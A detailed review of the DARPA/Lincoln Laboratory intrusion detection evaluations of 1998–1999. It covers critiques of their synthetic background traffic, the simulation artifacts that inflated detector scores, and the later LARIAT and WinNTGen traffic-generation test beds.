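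The 1999 evaluation counted a probe of ten packets or fewer as stealthy. McHugh noted that the background data apparently contained no benign probes or scans. A detector that raised an alert at every handful of probe packets could therefore catch the stealthy probes without raising false alarms, but on a real network it would overwhelm its operators. Many real sites deliberately ignore short scans, though they are easy to detect, because they are so frequent and seldom lead to anything worse. A detector set to ignore them would lose points in the evaluation.

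McHugh showed that the scoring gave no protection against Lincoln copying patterns from ordinary traffic and relabelling them, though he did not show that Lincoln had done this. The evaluators and participants needed to agree on how much probing counted as an attack, and he found no indication that they had. This concern applies less to user-to-root attacks, because an ordinary user who gains administrator privileges through a software bug has broken in, however normal the network traffic looks.

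### What Lincoln Laboratory answered and conceded

McHugh called the DARPA evaluation the only large-scale attempt he knew of to assess these systems objectively, and accepted that it allowed a rough comparison under common conditions. Several researchers credited it with much of their progress, but others complained that a third to a half of their effort had gone into evaluation tasks that brought them little or no benefit.

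In its papers from this period, the laboratory partly defended the evaluations but did not answer him point by point. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues wrote that the main purpose was to improve the participating systems by revealing their weaknesses. Haines, Rossey and Lippmann added in *Extending the DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluations* that the team had wanted to compare technical approaches and had not designed the tests for commercial or deployable products.

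This defence works well for the missed attacks. McHugh agreed that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks and that the background traffic had almost nothing to do with it, though he thought a much cheaper study could have found the same. The defence does not cover the false-alarm rates, because Lippmann and colleagues had also promised an "unbiased measurement of current performance levels" and plotted false alarms on every ROC curve.

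Lincoln came closest to validating the traffic with its keyword detectors. Lippmann and colleagues reported that a network-based system used by the Air Force had false-alarm rates similar to those of a simple keyword detector that the team had included as a reference in 1998. This is weak evidence that the traffic as a whole was realistic, because the team had tuned its keywords to the Air Force system's false alarms, which accounts for some of the agreement.

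Lippmann and colleagues published a list of ten ways their traffic resembled the base's. The list includes the websites people visited and the Unix commands they typed, but nothing about packet headers or malformed packets. They argued that traffic varies so much between places and times that false alarms at a particular site would be hard to predict from any evaluation. This is a good reason not to expect one dataset to represent every network, but the data still needs to be checked against at least one real network.

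The laboratory responded to criticism by writing a security policy for the simulated base for the 1999 evaluation and asking participants to explain their misses and false alarms, which McHugh and others had suggested. McHugh thanked the team for acting on some of his comments and called the 1999 analysis substantially better. But he thought the new scoring rules were worse in one respect, because they dropped sessions as the unit of analysis without replacing them.

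Haines and colleagues later listed the evaluation's limits as a simple network, few target machines, low-volume background traffic generated from probabilities, and simple scoring. By then, more than 160 sites had downloaded the data.

In 2000, Lippmann and colleagues said they planned to verify the false-alarm rates by running a few of the best systems on live traffic, the kind of test that McHugh had found missing. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Documentation*, an "Evaluation Re-think Workshop" that May brought together DARPA, researchers and laboratory staff, and resulted in a plan for the laboratory to spend the year producing more datasets.

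## How did simulation artifacts give attacks away?

McHugh suspected that the DARPA background traffic was too clean, but he did not search the recordings. Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan of the Florida Institute of Technology searched them after their own detectors scored suspiciously well on the 1999 data. They found that many attacks stood out for reasons unrelated to what the attacker did. Some attack packets had crossed one more router than the background traffic had. Others came from unfamiliar addresses, which harmless traffic in the simulation almost never did.

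### One hop too many

The first clue was the time-to-live (TTL) field in the packet header, which each router lowers by one. In *PHAD*, Mahoney and Chan (2001) described a detector that learns the normal values of 33 packet-header fields and flags packets with new values. They trained it on the attack-free traffic of week 3 and tested it on weeks 4 and 5. It detected 67 of the 201 attacks at ten false alarms a day, and 33 of those detections came from the TTL field. Without the TTL field, it detected 48.

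In more than 12 million training packets, the TTL was always 2, 32, 60, 62–64, 127–128 or 254–255. Most of the attacks detected through this field had a TTL of 253 or 126. Computers commonly start the TTL at 255 or 128, and each router lowers it by one, so these packets had probably crossed two routers. Mahoney and Chan thought the attacks likely came from a real machine two hops from the sniffer, while the machines producing background traffic were at most one hop away. Changing the attack machine's IP address did not hide this difference, because the address does not affect the number of hops.

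This explanation fits Lincoln's use of a dedicated attack machine, but Mahoney and Chan inferred it from the TTL values, and it doesn't account for all of them. Some background packets had a TTL of 62, two below the common starting value of 64.

Attackers sometimes manipulate the TTL so that a packet reaches the detector but expires before reaching the target. This requires small values, so it cannot explain TTLs of 126 or 253. One port-scanning program did set its own TTLs, between 36 and 52, and Mahoney and Chan later accepted those detections as genuine. They also recorded a million packets at their department's web server over nine hours and found 80 different TTLs. A detector trained on such varied traffic would be much less likely to flag a TTL of 253. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) reports the same artifact in a later dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2.

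### A detector that should not work

To find out how much simulation artifacts mattered, Mahoney and Chan (*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, 2003) built the Simple Anomaly Detector (SAD), a detector that "could not possibly work".

SAD examines only inbound TCP SYN packets, which outside computers send to open a connection. It reads one byte of each packet, at a position the user chooses. During training, it records which of the 256 possible values occur at least once. During testing, it raises an alert for any value that did not occur in training, unless there was another anomaly in the previous 60 seconds.

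Mahoney and Chan first trained SAD on week 1 and tested it on week 2, keeping the byte positions that detected at least one attack for every ten false alarms. The original participants had the same two weeks of data, with the attacks labelled, so any of them could have built SAD in 1999.

The researchers then trained SAD on week 3 and ran it on the test weeks, in which the inside sniffer had recorded evidence of 177 attacks. SAD read only the third byte of the source address and detected 79 of the attacks (45%), with 43 false alarms. It would have looked competitive with the four leading systems of 1999, which detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

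It did so well because the background traffic contained very few outside clients. In weeks 1 and 3, only 29 different addresses opened TCP connections to the simulated base. Those addresses could supply at most 29 of the 256 possible values for the third of an IP address's four bytes. An address chosen at random would have a third byte not seen in that traffic about nine times in ten.

SAD flagged attacks on public web servers, mail servers and a file server open to anonymous users. A new address is weak evidence of an attack on these services, because strangers are supposed to use them. It is more informative on a password-protected service, where a login from an unfamiliar place may be suspicious. Real attackers may well use new addresses, but so do many harmless visitors to real public servers, and the simulation left those visitors out.

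### Simulated and real traffic compared

Mahoney and Chan compared the attack-free DARPA weeks with traffic from their computer science department's main server. The server ran Solaris, held several faculty accounts and hosted several thousand web pages. They recorded 50 weekday samples of two million packets each between September and December 2002.

| Feature | DARPA 1999, weeks 1 and 3 | University server |
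|---|---|---|
| Inbound TCP SYN packets examined | 50,650 | 210,297 |
| Client addresses in those packets | 29 | 24,924 |
| TCP window sizes in those packets | 7 | 523 |
| Different first four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
| TTL values in all packets examined | 9 | 177 |
| Browser and other web-client names | 5 | 807 |
| Sender names in HELO mail greetings | 3 | 1,839 |
| Fragmented packets | None | 0.45% |

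Sample size alone cannot explain the difference in variety. The university sample has about four times as many SYN packets as the simulated one, but more than 800 times as many clients. The mail sample contains more simulated requests (18,241) than real ones (12,911), yet the real requests have far more sender names.

The recordings also confirmed McHugh's suspicion that the DARPA traffic lacked the crud found in real traffic. On the university server, every fragmented packet had a header that forbade fragmentation. About 0.02% of TCP packets had a wrong checksum, the number that lets a receiver detect damaged data, and some packets had values in fields that should have been empty. Mahoney and Chan found none of these faults in the DARPA traffic they checked.

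Real applications also produced irregular traffic. Web clients misspelled "Connection" with three n's or put the wrong spacing around a colon, and 3% of mail sessions skipped the customary greeting. Every mail session in the DARPA background traffic began with a greeting, but two attacks, a mail flood and a mail server exploit, omitted it. A rule requiring the greeting would therefore catch both attacks in the simulation without false alarms, but on the university server it would flag hundreds of ordinary sessions. An attacker could also evade the rule by adding the one-line greeting.

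TCP port numbers were less regular in the simulation than in real traffic. New values appeared at a higher rate in the DARPA data, mostly because its users transferred many files with FTP, which negotiates a new port for each transfer. Other differences had no effect on detection. For example, the type-of-service field, which can request special handling for a packet, had 4 values in the simulation and 44 on the real server, but it did not distinguish any of the DARPA attacks.

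### Why a growing count means more false alarms

A detector like SAD flags any value as an anomaly the first time it appears. Suppose 29 client addresses appear during a week of training. If the count has stopped growing by then, the attacker's address is the only new one the following week, and the detector raises no false alarms. But if harmless new clients keep arriving, it raises false alarms for many of them, however long it trained.

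Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic, and only one first appeared in the second half. On the university server, 53% of the addresses, about 13,000, first appeared in the second half. That is more than 500 for each day of recording, while the evaluation's limit was ten false alarms a day. Nearly half of the server's clients opened only one connection in the whole sample, so more training would not have helped a detector recognize new clients.

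Many other fields in the real traffic roughly followed the same pattern, a Zipf distribution. A few values are very common, about half of the distinct values occur only once, and new values keep appearing as the sample grows. Words in English text are distributed similarly.

A wider range of normal values can also hide attacks. If harmless packets sometimes arrive with a TTL of 253, a detector trained on them will not flag an attack for having that value. Background traffic with a narrow range of values can therefore make a detector look better by lowering its false-alarm rate and raising its detection rate.

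Most of Mahoney and Chan's detectors are more refined than SAD, because they score each new value by how surprising it is:

score = t · n / r

Here n is the number of training observations of a field, r is the number of different values among them, and t is the time since the field's last anomaly. If n observations produced r different values, the chance that the next one is new is roughly r/n, so a detector that gives rare events high scores should use n/r. The score is also multiplied by t because new values tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone installs a program. The first anomaly after a long quiet period therefore gets a high score, and those soon after it get lower ones.

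The training sequence AABBB has five observations, so n = 5, and two different values, so r = 2. If C comes next, the last anomaly was the first B, three steps earlier, so t = 3 and the score is 3 × 5 / 2 = 7.5. If another C followed immediately, t would be 1 and the score 2.5, because the detector does not add C to its list of normal values after training.

The formula makes the address artifact worse because it gives heavy weight to a field that seemed almost perfectly predictable in training. For the client address, n/r is 50,650/29, or about 1,750, in the simulated SYN packets and 210,297/24,924, or about 8.4, in the university packets. With the same t, an unfamiliar address would score about 200 times higher in the simulation.

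### Too few computers behind the traffic

Lincoln's programmers might have modelled each computer wrongly, or they might have modelled each one well but used too few. In a longer version of their report, *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data* (2003), Mahoney and Chan tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first compared SYN packets from the simulated base's Solaris machine with those from the real Solaris server. The packets looked nearly identical. Both machines always used a TTL of 255 and the same kind of TCP options, and each used only one or two window sizes.

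The real and simulated traffic differed in the inbound packets, which came from many clients. In this smaller comparison, about 7,000 real packets contained 65 different TTL values and 40 window sizes, while about 29,000 simulated packets contained seven of each, so the simulated clients looked much like a single computer.

Mahoney and Chan also checked the timing. Over longer intervals, busy and quiet moments average out more slowly on real networks than they do when events arrive independently, as in the Poisson process that started Lincoln's browsing sessions. The Hurst parameter measures this on a scale from 0.5, for independent arrivals, to 1, for traffic that is equally bursty over every interval. Mahoney and Chan reported that the simulated traffic usually scored about the same as the real traffic or higher. For inbound SYN packets it scored slightly lower, at 0.59 to 0.69, compared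 with 0.67 to 0.75 for the real traffic.

They concluded that the likely problem was too few independent sources. This fits the design of the test bed, where the emulated hosts shared the network software of a few Linux machines. More elaborate scripts for the simulated secretaries and programmers would not have fixed this, because the operating systems filled in the packet headers.

### Mixing in real traffic

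Mahoney and Chan wanted to keep the dataset, which had been expensive to make and contained many labelled attacks. They thought Lincoln had simulated most of the attacks correctly, partly because nearly all of them used published attack code. One exception was smurf, a flood of replies that Lincoln had to imitate. Its packets had faulty checksums that a detector could pick up but a real smurf attack would not produce.

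Their remedy was to add an hour of university traffic to each hour of DARPA traffic. They shifted the timestamps of the real packets so that both seemed to have crossed the same network at the same time. They left the simulated background in place, and a short argument shows why it does little harm. If a field has r_S different values in the simulated traffic and r_R in the real traffic, the number in the mixture, r_M, must satisfy

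max(r_S, r_R) ≤ r_M ≤ r_S + r_R

With the client counts above, the mixture would have between 24,924 and 24,953 addresses, almost the same as the real traffic alone. The method therefore works without anyone identifying each artifact first. It fails when the real traffic has few or no examples of a field. For example, the university server had no telnet traffic, so mixing could not correct any artifacts in the DARPA telnet sessions.

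A detector must also be unable to tell the simulated traffic from the real traffic. All the inbound university traffic went to one address, so a detector that builds a separate model for each destination could learn the simulated hosts' traffic without the real traffic mixed in and keep exploiting the artifacts. Mahoney and Chan altered some detectors, and in one case the data, to prevent this.

The table shows what happened to SAD. Each cell gives attacks detected, out of 177, followed by false alarms.

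| Byte that SAD reads | DARPA traffic | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Source address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| Window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| TCP options, fourth byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 255 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

The best version of SAD fell from 79 detections to none. It also raised no false alarms, which means every value of the third byte in the test traffic had already occurred in training. With the TCP options, the real traffic kept producing new values, so SAD raised 255 false alarms and detected no attacks.

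The four detections by the first address byte make sense because all four were of neptune, an attack that floods a server with SYN packets from forged addresses. These addresses began with 10 or 11, ranges that no legitimate client used, so they remained unusual among real traffic.

### Five full detectors on the mixed traffic

SAD was a demonstration, so Mahoney and Chan repeated the test with five serious detectors. They had built PHAD, ALAD, LERAD and NETAD themselves. The fifth, SPADE, was an add-on for the widely used IDS Snort. NETAD had the best published result, detecting 132 of 185 attacks at 100 false alarms (Mahoney, 2002, *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection Based on Packet Bytes*).

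For each detection, the researchers judged whether the feature that triggered the alert was plausibly connected to the attack, using rules they called "somewhat subjective". They accepted a detection based on an unusual source address if the attacker had forged the address or had attacked a password-protected service, but not if the target was a public web server. They accepted one based on a fragmented packet if the attack worked by sending fragments. They rejected every detection of a user-to-root attack, because they thought no network feature should reveal one.

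The table gives plausible detections out of all detections. SPADE was allowed 200 false alarms and the others 100.

| Detector | What it models | DARPA traffic | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADE, with source address | Addresses and ports of SYN packets | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 1 |
| PHAD, without TTL | Packet headers | 31 of 51 (61%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| ALAD | Inbound connections, with fixed rules | 16 of 47 (34%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
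| LERAD | Inbound connections, with learned rules | 49 of 87 (56%) | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| NETAD | Bytes of selected packets | 61 of 128 (48%) | 27 of 41 (67%) |

Every detector found fewer attacks in the mixed traffic, but a larger share of its detections was plausible. The effect of the address artifact was clearest in LERAD, where 26 detections depended mainly on the source address in the DARPA traffic and none did in the mixed traffic. In a separate run with the TTL field restored to PHAD, detections that depended mainly on the TTL fell from 36 to 2.

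SPADE is a useful check because its user can choose which features it models. When it used the source address, its detections fell from six to one or two, depending on which weeks of university traffic the researchers added. In its default mode, which uses only the destination address and port, it made eight detections before mixing and seven to nine afterwards. The added traffic therefore removed detections that relied on the suspect source address rather than making every attack harder to detect, although the numbers are very small.

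Mixing also removed some plausible detections. Across the other four detectors, the totals in the table fell by 207, of which Mahoney and Chan had considered 131 implausible and 76 plausible. Real traffic raises more false alarms, so a detector limited to 100 must use a stricter threshold and will miss some attacks it could otherwise detect for good reasons. LERAD tests its rules on the last part of the training data and discards any that raise false alarms there. It discarded 10–20% of its rules on the DARPA traffic and 50% on the mixture.

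In his dissertation, *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks*, Mahoney (2003) applied the lesson to his own headline result and called it misleading. His best system had detected 75% of novel attacks by unauthorised users at ten false alarms a day. He estimated that 30% was realistic on the university network, or 47% if the operator accepted 50 false alarms a day.

### The limits of one university server

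All the real traffic came from one server, and Mahoney and Chan warned against generalising from it. The server was a poor match for an Air Force base in some ways. Search engine crawlers visited it constantly and were among its most common web clients. A base might have far fewer outside visitors, so we can't treat 24,924 as the correct number of clients for Lincoln's simulation. But the base ran public web and mail servers, and it is hard to believe that almost no new clients would contact them in the second half of the sample.

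The university traffic was also more than three years newer, so some of its variety came from software and protocols that had spread since 1999, such as a later version of the web protocol HTTP. A firewall protected the server and probably removed some odd packets, which would make the real traffic look cleaner than it was. The TTL finding depends less on the comparison with university traffic, because the DARPA attacks had TTL values that were absent from DARPA's own training traffic.

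The real traffic also contained attacks. The researchers found 33 suspicious web requests, including probes for a back door left by the Code Red worm, but the recording was too large for them to label every attack. A detector that trains on unnoticed attacks may learn to treat similar ones as normal, and any unlabeled attack it flags during testing counts as a false alarm. Both errors make detectors look worse, so the true detection rates on this network may have been somewhat higher than those measured on the mixed traffic.

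Other researchers could not repeat the experiment exactly because Mahoney published the mixing program but withheld the university traffic for privacy reasons. He invited them to use their own recordings. The study also covers only the 1999 traffic inside the base. Mahoney and Chan expected the 1998 traffic and the outside recordings to have the same faults, because Lincoln had generated them in the same way. They thought the host logs might not have these faults, since real operating systems and applications had written the logs.

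### A second comparison, with NetADHICT

Six years later, Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada compared the data with a different real network in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (2009). They used NetADHICT, a tool that sorts packets by their contents without needing to know the protocols. It builds a decision tree in which each branch tests whether a packet has particular bytes at a particular position. When too many packets collect in one group, the tool adds a test that splits the group roughly in half, and it removes groups that stay nearly empty. It draws the tree every ten minutes, so a viewer can watch the mix of traffic change.

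The tree changes slowly on working networks because the same machines keep exchanging the same kinds of messages. It "strobed" on the DARPA data, as bursts of traffic created new groups that emptied when the bursts ended and soon disappeared. In the second week, for example, the network carried 2,843 packets in one ten-minute period and 350 in the next.

Traffic was also strangely low at night, sometimes falling to a few hundred packets in ten minutes on a network that supposedly had thousands of machines. Traffic in the group's own laboratory, which had about half a dozen servers and a dozen or so desktop computers, never dropped below a steady level of thousands of packets. One likely reason is that most of the simulated machines existed only as addresses, while real computers check for updates and announce themselves to other machines on the network all night.

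Brown and colleagues inferred that many of the simulated Domain Name System (DNS) lookups led to no further communication. Computers use DNS to look up the address behind a name, usually just before they contact that address. About 85% of packets in the first 40 minutes of the second week were DNS traffic. DNS made up 60% of packets in a separate ten-minute period shortly after midnight, and most of the rest came from routers and clocks, which rarely need lookups.

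These findings don't necessarily contradict Mahoney and Chan's conclusion that the timing was realistic. Traffic can have realistic bursts over a few minutes and still be much too quiet at night, and the Hurst estimates covered intervals of only up to 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. They also counted packets without regard to how the mix of contents changed.

The Carleton comparison has weaknesses. The laboratory's traffic was about a decade newer and contained no telnet, which made up over a quarter of the DARPA packets that week. Brown and colleagues said the laboratory's traffic behaved much like that of a university network and a small company they had also studied. They showed that the DARPA traffic was unrealistic over time, but they did not run any intrusion detectors, so they did not show that this helped anyone detect the attacks.

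## How does LARIAT generate users and traffic?

While researchers elsewhere studied the DARPA recordings, MIT Lincoln Laboratory rebuilt the test bed that had produced them so that other laboratories could run their own experiments. The resulting software, the Lincoln Adaptable Real-time Information Assurance Testbed (LARIAT), prepares a test network, fills it with synthetic users, launches attacks at chosen times and resets the machines afterwards.

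Rossey, Cunningham and colleagues (2002) report in *LARIAT* that their team had needed roughly four months to properly evaluate each new intrusion detection system (IDS). Much of that time went into learning the system, adapting it to recorded data and writing software to read its alerts. Recorded data also couldn't be used to test products that query suspicious computers or change network settings in response to an attack, because a recording can't react. LARIAT runs live, so these products can work as they would on a real network.

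### The eight steps of an experiment

The experimenter chooses the settings, and a control program called the director automates the rest. Rossey and colleagues divide an experiment into eight steps:

1. Select a profile. The experimenter picks or edits a description of the background traffic, chooses the attacks and sets how long the experiment will run.
2. Discover the network. The software checks that it can reach the machines and services. In an earlier description by Haines and colleagues, this step was only a placeholder for a planned feature.
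3. Initialise the network. The director resets user accounts, clears logs and stops processes left over from earlier runs.
4. Distribute the configuration. The director sends each machine its settings.
5. Set the preconditions. Each traffic generator writes a script for every session it will run and schedules the scripts. The software also creates any conditions that the test requires, such as a file server open to anonymous users.
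6. Run the traffic. Sessions and attacks start at their scheduled times while the operator watches their progress.
7. Verify and score. The software searches the attacker's logs and the victim machine for evidence that each attack worked. It stores the IDS's alerts, but in 2002 it could not yet score them because each vendor used its own alert format.
8. Clean up. Scripts undo the effects of each attack, sometimes by restoring a whole hard drive, and archive the traffic scripts.

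Attacks in the DARPA evaluations had often failed for reasons that were hard to predict. Without the check in step 7, an evaluator might blame a detector for missing an attack that never happened. The resets in steps 3 and 8 ensure that every run starts from the same state. According to Haines and colleagues, LARIAT can also replay the archived scripts from an entire run, so a developer can change a detector and test it again on the same simulated working day. But because the scripts are written in advance, the simulated users cannot react to events such as a server failing.

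### From a traffic profile to a user session

A traffic profile lists the services people use, such as web browsing, mail and file transfer. For each service, it gives the expected number of new sessions in every 15-minute interval of the day, which makes 96 numbers per service. Lincoln based its profiles on traffic it recorded at a US military base. An experimenter can change the numbers for one service, or scale the numbers for all services with a global multiplier.

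Suppose a profile gives an expected 30 file-transfer sessions between 10:00 and 10:15. Rossey and colleagues do not explain how LARIAT turns this expected number into an actual one, but the 1999 evaluation used a Poisson process to start browsing sessions. If LARIAT does the same for file transfers, the standard deviation is √30, or about 5.5 sessions. Most runs would then have between 19 and 41 sessions, and only about 7% would have exactly 30.

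If the experimenter sets the multiplier to 2, the expected number becomes 60 and the standard deviation √60, or about 7.7. Most runs would then have between 45 and 75 sessions, and the average gap between them would shrink from 30 seconds to 15. But the extra sessions come from the same scripts, programs and addresses, so a detector would probably raise about twice as many false alarms of the same kinds. It would still raise none for odd traffic that the scripts never produce, such as the malformed packets that McHugh found missing from the descriptions of the DARPA data.

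The profile controls when sessions start, and separate models of managers, programmers, secretaries and system administrators determine what happens in them. For example, Rossey and colleagues chart how likely five simulated programmers are to run various commands over telnet. The scripts use the same extended version of Expect as the DARPA evaluations.

*WinNTGen* (Boothe-Rabek, 2003), a master's thesis at MIT, reports that each LARIAT session produces mainly one type of traffic. Under the earlier DARPA scripts, a simulated employee might log in to a server, transfer a file, test a connection, look up an address and log out in one session. LARIAT's narrower sessions give the experimenter more precise control over the mix of services, but they are less like the way people work.

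### The machines behind the addresses

LARIAT kept the method of making a few Linux machines appear to be many computers. In the smallest setup, one traffic generator emulates about 30 addresses inside the organisation and another emulates about 30 outside it. A third machine emulates about 2,500 internet sites, with pages copied from real ones. The simulated users also connect to real servers running Solaris, Linux and Windows 2000. These servers are the attackers' targets, and they can run a host-based IDS.

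Two details of this design could have removed clues that Mahoney and Chan found in the 1999 data. The attacker can use any address that belongs to the traffic generator, so an attack doesn't have to come from an unfamiliar address. In a diagram of the smallest setup, the attacker also shares a machine with a traffic generator, so attack and background packets from that machine would have the same starting TTL and cross the same number of routers. Rossey and colleagues do not say they chose either arrangement for this purpose, and experimenters could launch attacks from other machines.

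The smallest setup still has very few outside clients. It has about 30 outside addresses, close to the 29 that Mahoney and Chan counted in the attack-free 1999 traffic. Experimenters can add more traffic generators, each with its own group of users. But the emulated computers on each generator still share one machine's network software, and this kind of sharing probably caused the uniform packet headers in the DARPA data.

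### Keeping control messages out of the traffic

LARIAT builds an attack from reusable components, such as a network scan, a break-in and the theft of a file. Each component's description lists what it needs and provides. For example, if a scan fails to find the firewall, LARIAT skips any later component that needs the firewall's location.

The attacking machines need information about their targets, their start times and the results of earlier components. LARIAT keeps this in a file called the knowledge base. The director sends the file to every machine involved in an attack before the run and collects it afterwards.

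If the director instead sent the attacking machine a start command at 13:34, a sniffer might record that command just before the first attack packet. An anomaly detector could then get credit for flagging the command, although real intruders don't receive commands from a test director. Rossey and colleagues say they distributed the file in advance to keep such artifacts out of the traffic.

This precaution covers the coordination of attacks, but other control messages may remain. Boothe-Rabek warned that viewing statistics during a run creates control traffic that may interfere with the evaluation. An experimenter who wants to avoid this traffic may have to wait until the run ends to view them.

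### Adding Windows users

When Lincoln and NIST discussed using LARIAT to evaluate commercial detectors, vendors worried about the low traffic volume and the lack of Windows traffic. Boothe-Rabek cites 2002 surveys that found Microsoft systems on roughly 80% to 90% of workstations. The 1999 evaluation had included little of the traffic that Windows machines exchange when people log in to an office network or open shared folders.

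Boothe-Rabek's program, WinNTGen, produces this traffic by operating real Windows applications, so the programmer does not have to imitate Microsoft's protocols. It can browse the web with Internet Explorer, look through shared folders with Windows Explorer, and send and check mail with Outlook.

The original plan was to make one Windows computer look like many, as the Linux generators did. Boothe-Rabek tried to design filters to change the addresses in outgoing packets, but Windows also puts information about the computer inside the messages. For example, a login ticket in the Kerberos authentication system contains the computer's network address in encrypted form, so a filter cannot easily change it. Boothe-Rabek gave up and assigned one simulated user to each computer. This made large tests expensive, but it also meant that a network of 50 Windows users would run 50 separate copies of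 the operating system.

#### How a Windows user chooses and waits

WinNTGen models each application as a set of possible actions, with probabilities for moving from one to the next. Boothe-Rabek estimated the probabilities by recording seven members of an information assurance group as they browsed websites and folders for a week. The table shows what they did in Internet Explorer after following a link.

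| Next action | Times recorded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another link | 1,037 | 0.50 |
| Go back | 519 | 0.25 |
| Open a page in some other way, such as typing its address | 415 | 0.20 |
| Close the browser | 104 | 0.05 |
| Choose a saved favourite | 21 | 0.01 |

A simulated user who has just followed a link picks the next action at random with these probabilities. The user may also switch to another application and later return to the same point in the browser. The applications cannot pass information to each other, so a simulated user cannot copy a web address into an email.

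The program also has to decide how long the user waits before the next action. The DARPA scripts had drawn pauses from an exponential distribution, in which very long pauses almost never occur. The recorded users often acted within seconds, but sometimes left the browser alone for many minutes. Boothe-Rabek therefore used an exponential distribution for short pauses and a Pareto distribution, which makes very long values much more common, for the rest. The share of pauses that last no more than x seconds is

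D(x) = 1 − e^(−x/λ) for x ≤ b

D(x) = 1 − (β/x)^α for x > b

For the pause between following one link and the next, Boothe-Rabek chose λ = 9, α = 1.1, β = 5 and a breakpoint b of 10 seconds. With these values, nearly 4% of pauses last longer than 100 seconds, compared with about 1 in 67,000 under the exponential formula alone. The two formulas give slightly different values at the breakpoint, so the fit is approximate.

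Other parts of the model were not based on data. Boothe-Rabek arbitrarily chose a working day of 8:30 to 5:00. He did not record anyone using Outlook, so the experimenter sets how often the simulated user sends and checks mail. In the thesis's worked example, the user sends four messages and checks mail twenty times every minute, which might suit a stress test but does not resemble how an office worker uses email.

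A second MIT thesis, *Modeling how users interact with Windows Outlook to crate realistic email traffic* (Hsu, 2007), replaced this mail model with one based on recordings of seven real users. The new model covers 20 common actions and 76 transitions between them. Hsu found that the seven people behaved differently, so he built a separate model for each. This suggests that a single average model, like the one in WinNTGen's browser, may hide differences that matter to a detector that learns each employee's habits.

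#### What the WinNTGen test measured

Boothe-Rabek tested WinNTGen's realism by comparing its packets with those generated when a person performed the same actions. The login traffic was effectively the same, except for the order of some overlapping exchanges. This was expected, because WinNTGen logs in by entering a name and password in the normal Windows dialog box.

Mail was less realistic because a simulated user wrote and sent a message in under a second, whereas a person pauses to type, and Outlook may contact the mail server to complete a recipient's name. For other application traffic, the thesis presents graphs of simulated actions and the packets they caused. Opening a web page produced a burst of packets, as one would expect.

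The comparison shows that WinNTGen can produce authentic packets for a given action, but not that real employees would choose the same actions in the same order. Boothe-Rabek considered it meaningless to compare simulated and real users' actions, because the models were not meant to predict what a person would do. But an anomaly detector that profiles employees examines those choices. The thesis also did not test whether any detector raised similar numbers of false alarms on the simulated and real traffic.

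### LARIAT among Lincoln's later range tools

By the mid-2010s, LARIAT was one of several tools that Lincoln used to build and run cyber ranges. *Advanced Tools for Cyber Ranges* (Braje, 2016) describes how they work together. Operators had often kept one description of a network for building it and another for generating its traffic. When the two differed, the traffic generator might try to use machines that were missing or had different settings, and staff lost time finding the mistakes.

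Lincoln therefore developed the Common Cyber Event Representation, a shared format for describing computers, subnetworks, routes and firewall rules. Software can check a description for errors before anyone books time on an expensive range. A second tool, Automatic Live Instantiation of a Virtual Environment (ALIVE), reads the description and builds the network from virtual machines. It installs operating systems, browsers, office software and mail servers, and creates the simulated users' accounts and mailboxes. LARIAT then runs those users from the same description.

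Virtual machines reduced the cost of giving each user a separate computer, since one physical machine could host several. Braje acknowledges that this approach still limits the size of the network and how much traffic the hardware can produce. But the simulated users can click on malicious links and open infected files, and an attacker can take over their computers and use them to reach others. An address emulated by a Linux traffic generator has no workstation behind it to attack. When an exercise needed more traffic, Lincoln added packet-level traffic from BreakingPoint, a commercial generator.

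The later version of LARIAT controls many applications through their programming interfaces. For applications without a suitable interface, Lincoln built K0ALA, which recognises buttons and text boxes in an image of the screen and sends mouse movements and keystrokes. K0ALA can do this from outside the user's computer, which should leave fewer traces of the test software in the computer's logs (the zero in its name stands for "0 Artifact").

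A range without an internet connection also needs websites for its users to visit. Lincoln copied a few pages from each of tens of thousands of sites and made deeper copies of others. It could not copy a service such as Gmail, so it substituted Zimbra, an open-source mail program. Braje admits that the resulting traffic does not exactly match Gmail's, but considers the user's interactions more important in most exercises. That may be reasonable for training people, but the argument is weaker when the detector under test examines the details of web traffic.

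Larger ranges also made it harder to tell whether the background traffic was running properly. Braje shows a graph from one exercise in which successful website visits fell sharply partway through the day, perhaps because a server was overloaded or a router was misconfigured. An evaluator who missed the drop might credit a detector with a low false-alarm rate when much of the benign traffic had stopped.

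To catch such failures, the later LARIAT has its users report their status to a central server throughout a run and send it logs of their actions. The 2002 design, by contrast, sent attack instructions in advance to keep control messages off the network. Braje does not say whether the reports travel over a separate network. If they use the test network, evaluators need to remove them from the data or make sure detectors cannot exploit them.

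### Which complaints did LARIAT answer?

LARIAT addressed the complaint about traffic volume. Three of its traffic generators could saturate a 100-megabit network. The 1999 data averaged 400 kilobits per second according to Rossey and colleagues, or about a tenth of that based on the published daily total. Evaluators could use LARIAT to test whether a detector kept up with heavy traffic, but higher volume alone does not make traffic more varied.

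Lincoln's standard LARIAT network also improved on the 1999 test bed by adding a firewall and a separate zone for a public web server. The firewall let in only web requests to that server, mail to one internal machine and encrypted logins to another. Organisations could connect LARIAT to their own test networks. One laboratory did this to measure how many user connections several high-speed firewalls could sustain.

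Repeatability improved most, thanks to the automatic resets and archived scripts, though repeatable results can still be wrong.

Rossey and colleagues call LARIAT's traffic realistic, but neither they nor Braje reports a comparison of false alarms on synthetic and real traffic, which McHugh had found missing. Haines and colleagues argued that background traffic needs to be realistic only in the features that a detector examines. If a detector ignores ICMP, the protocol computers use for error messages and connection checks, evaluators do not need to simulate ICMP traffic well. This would make validation much more manageable, provided that evaluators know what the detector examines, which vendors of commercial products often do not reveal.

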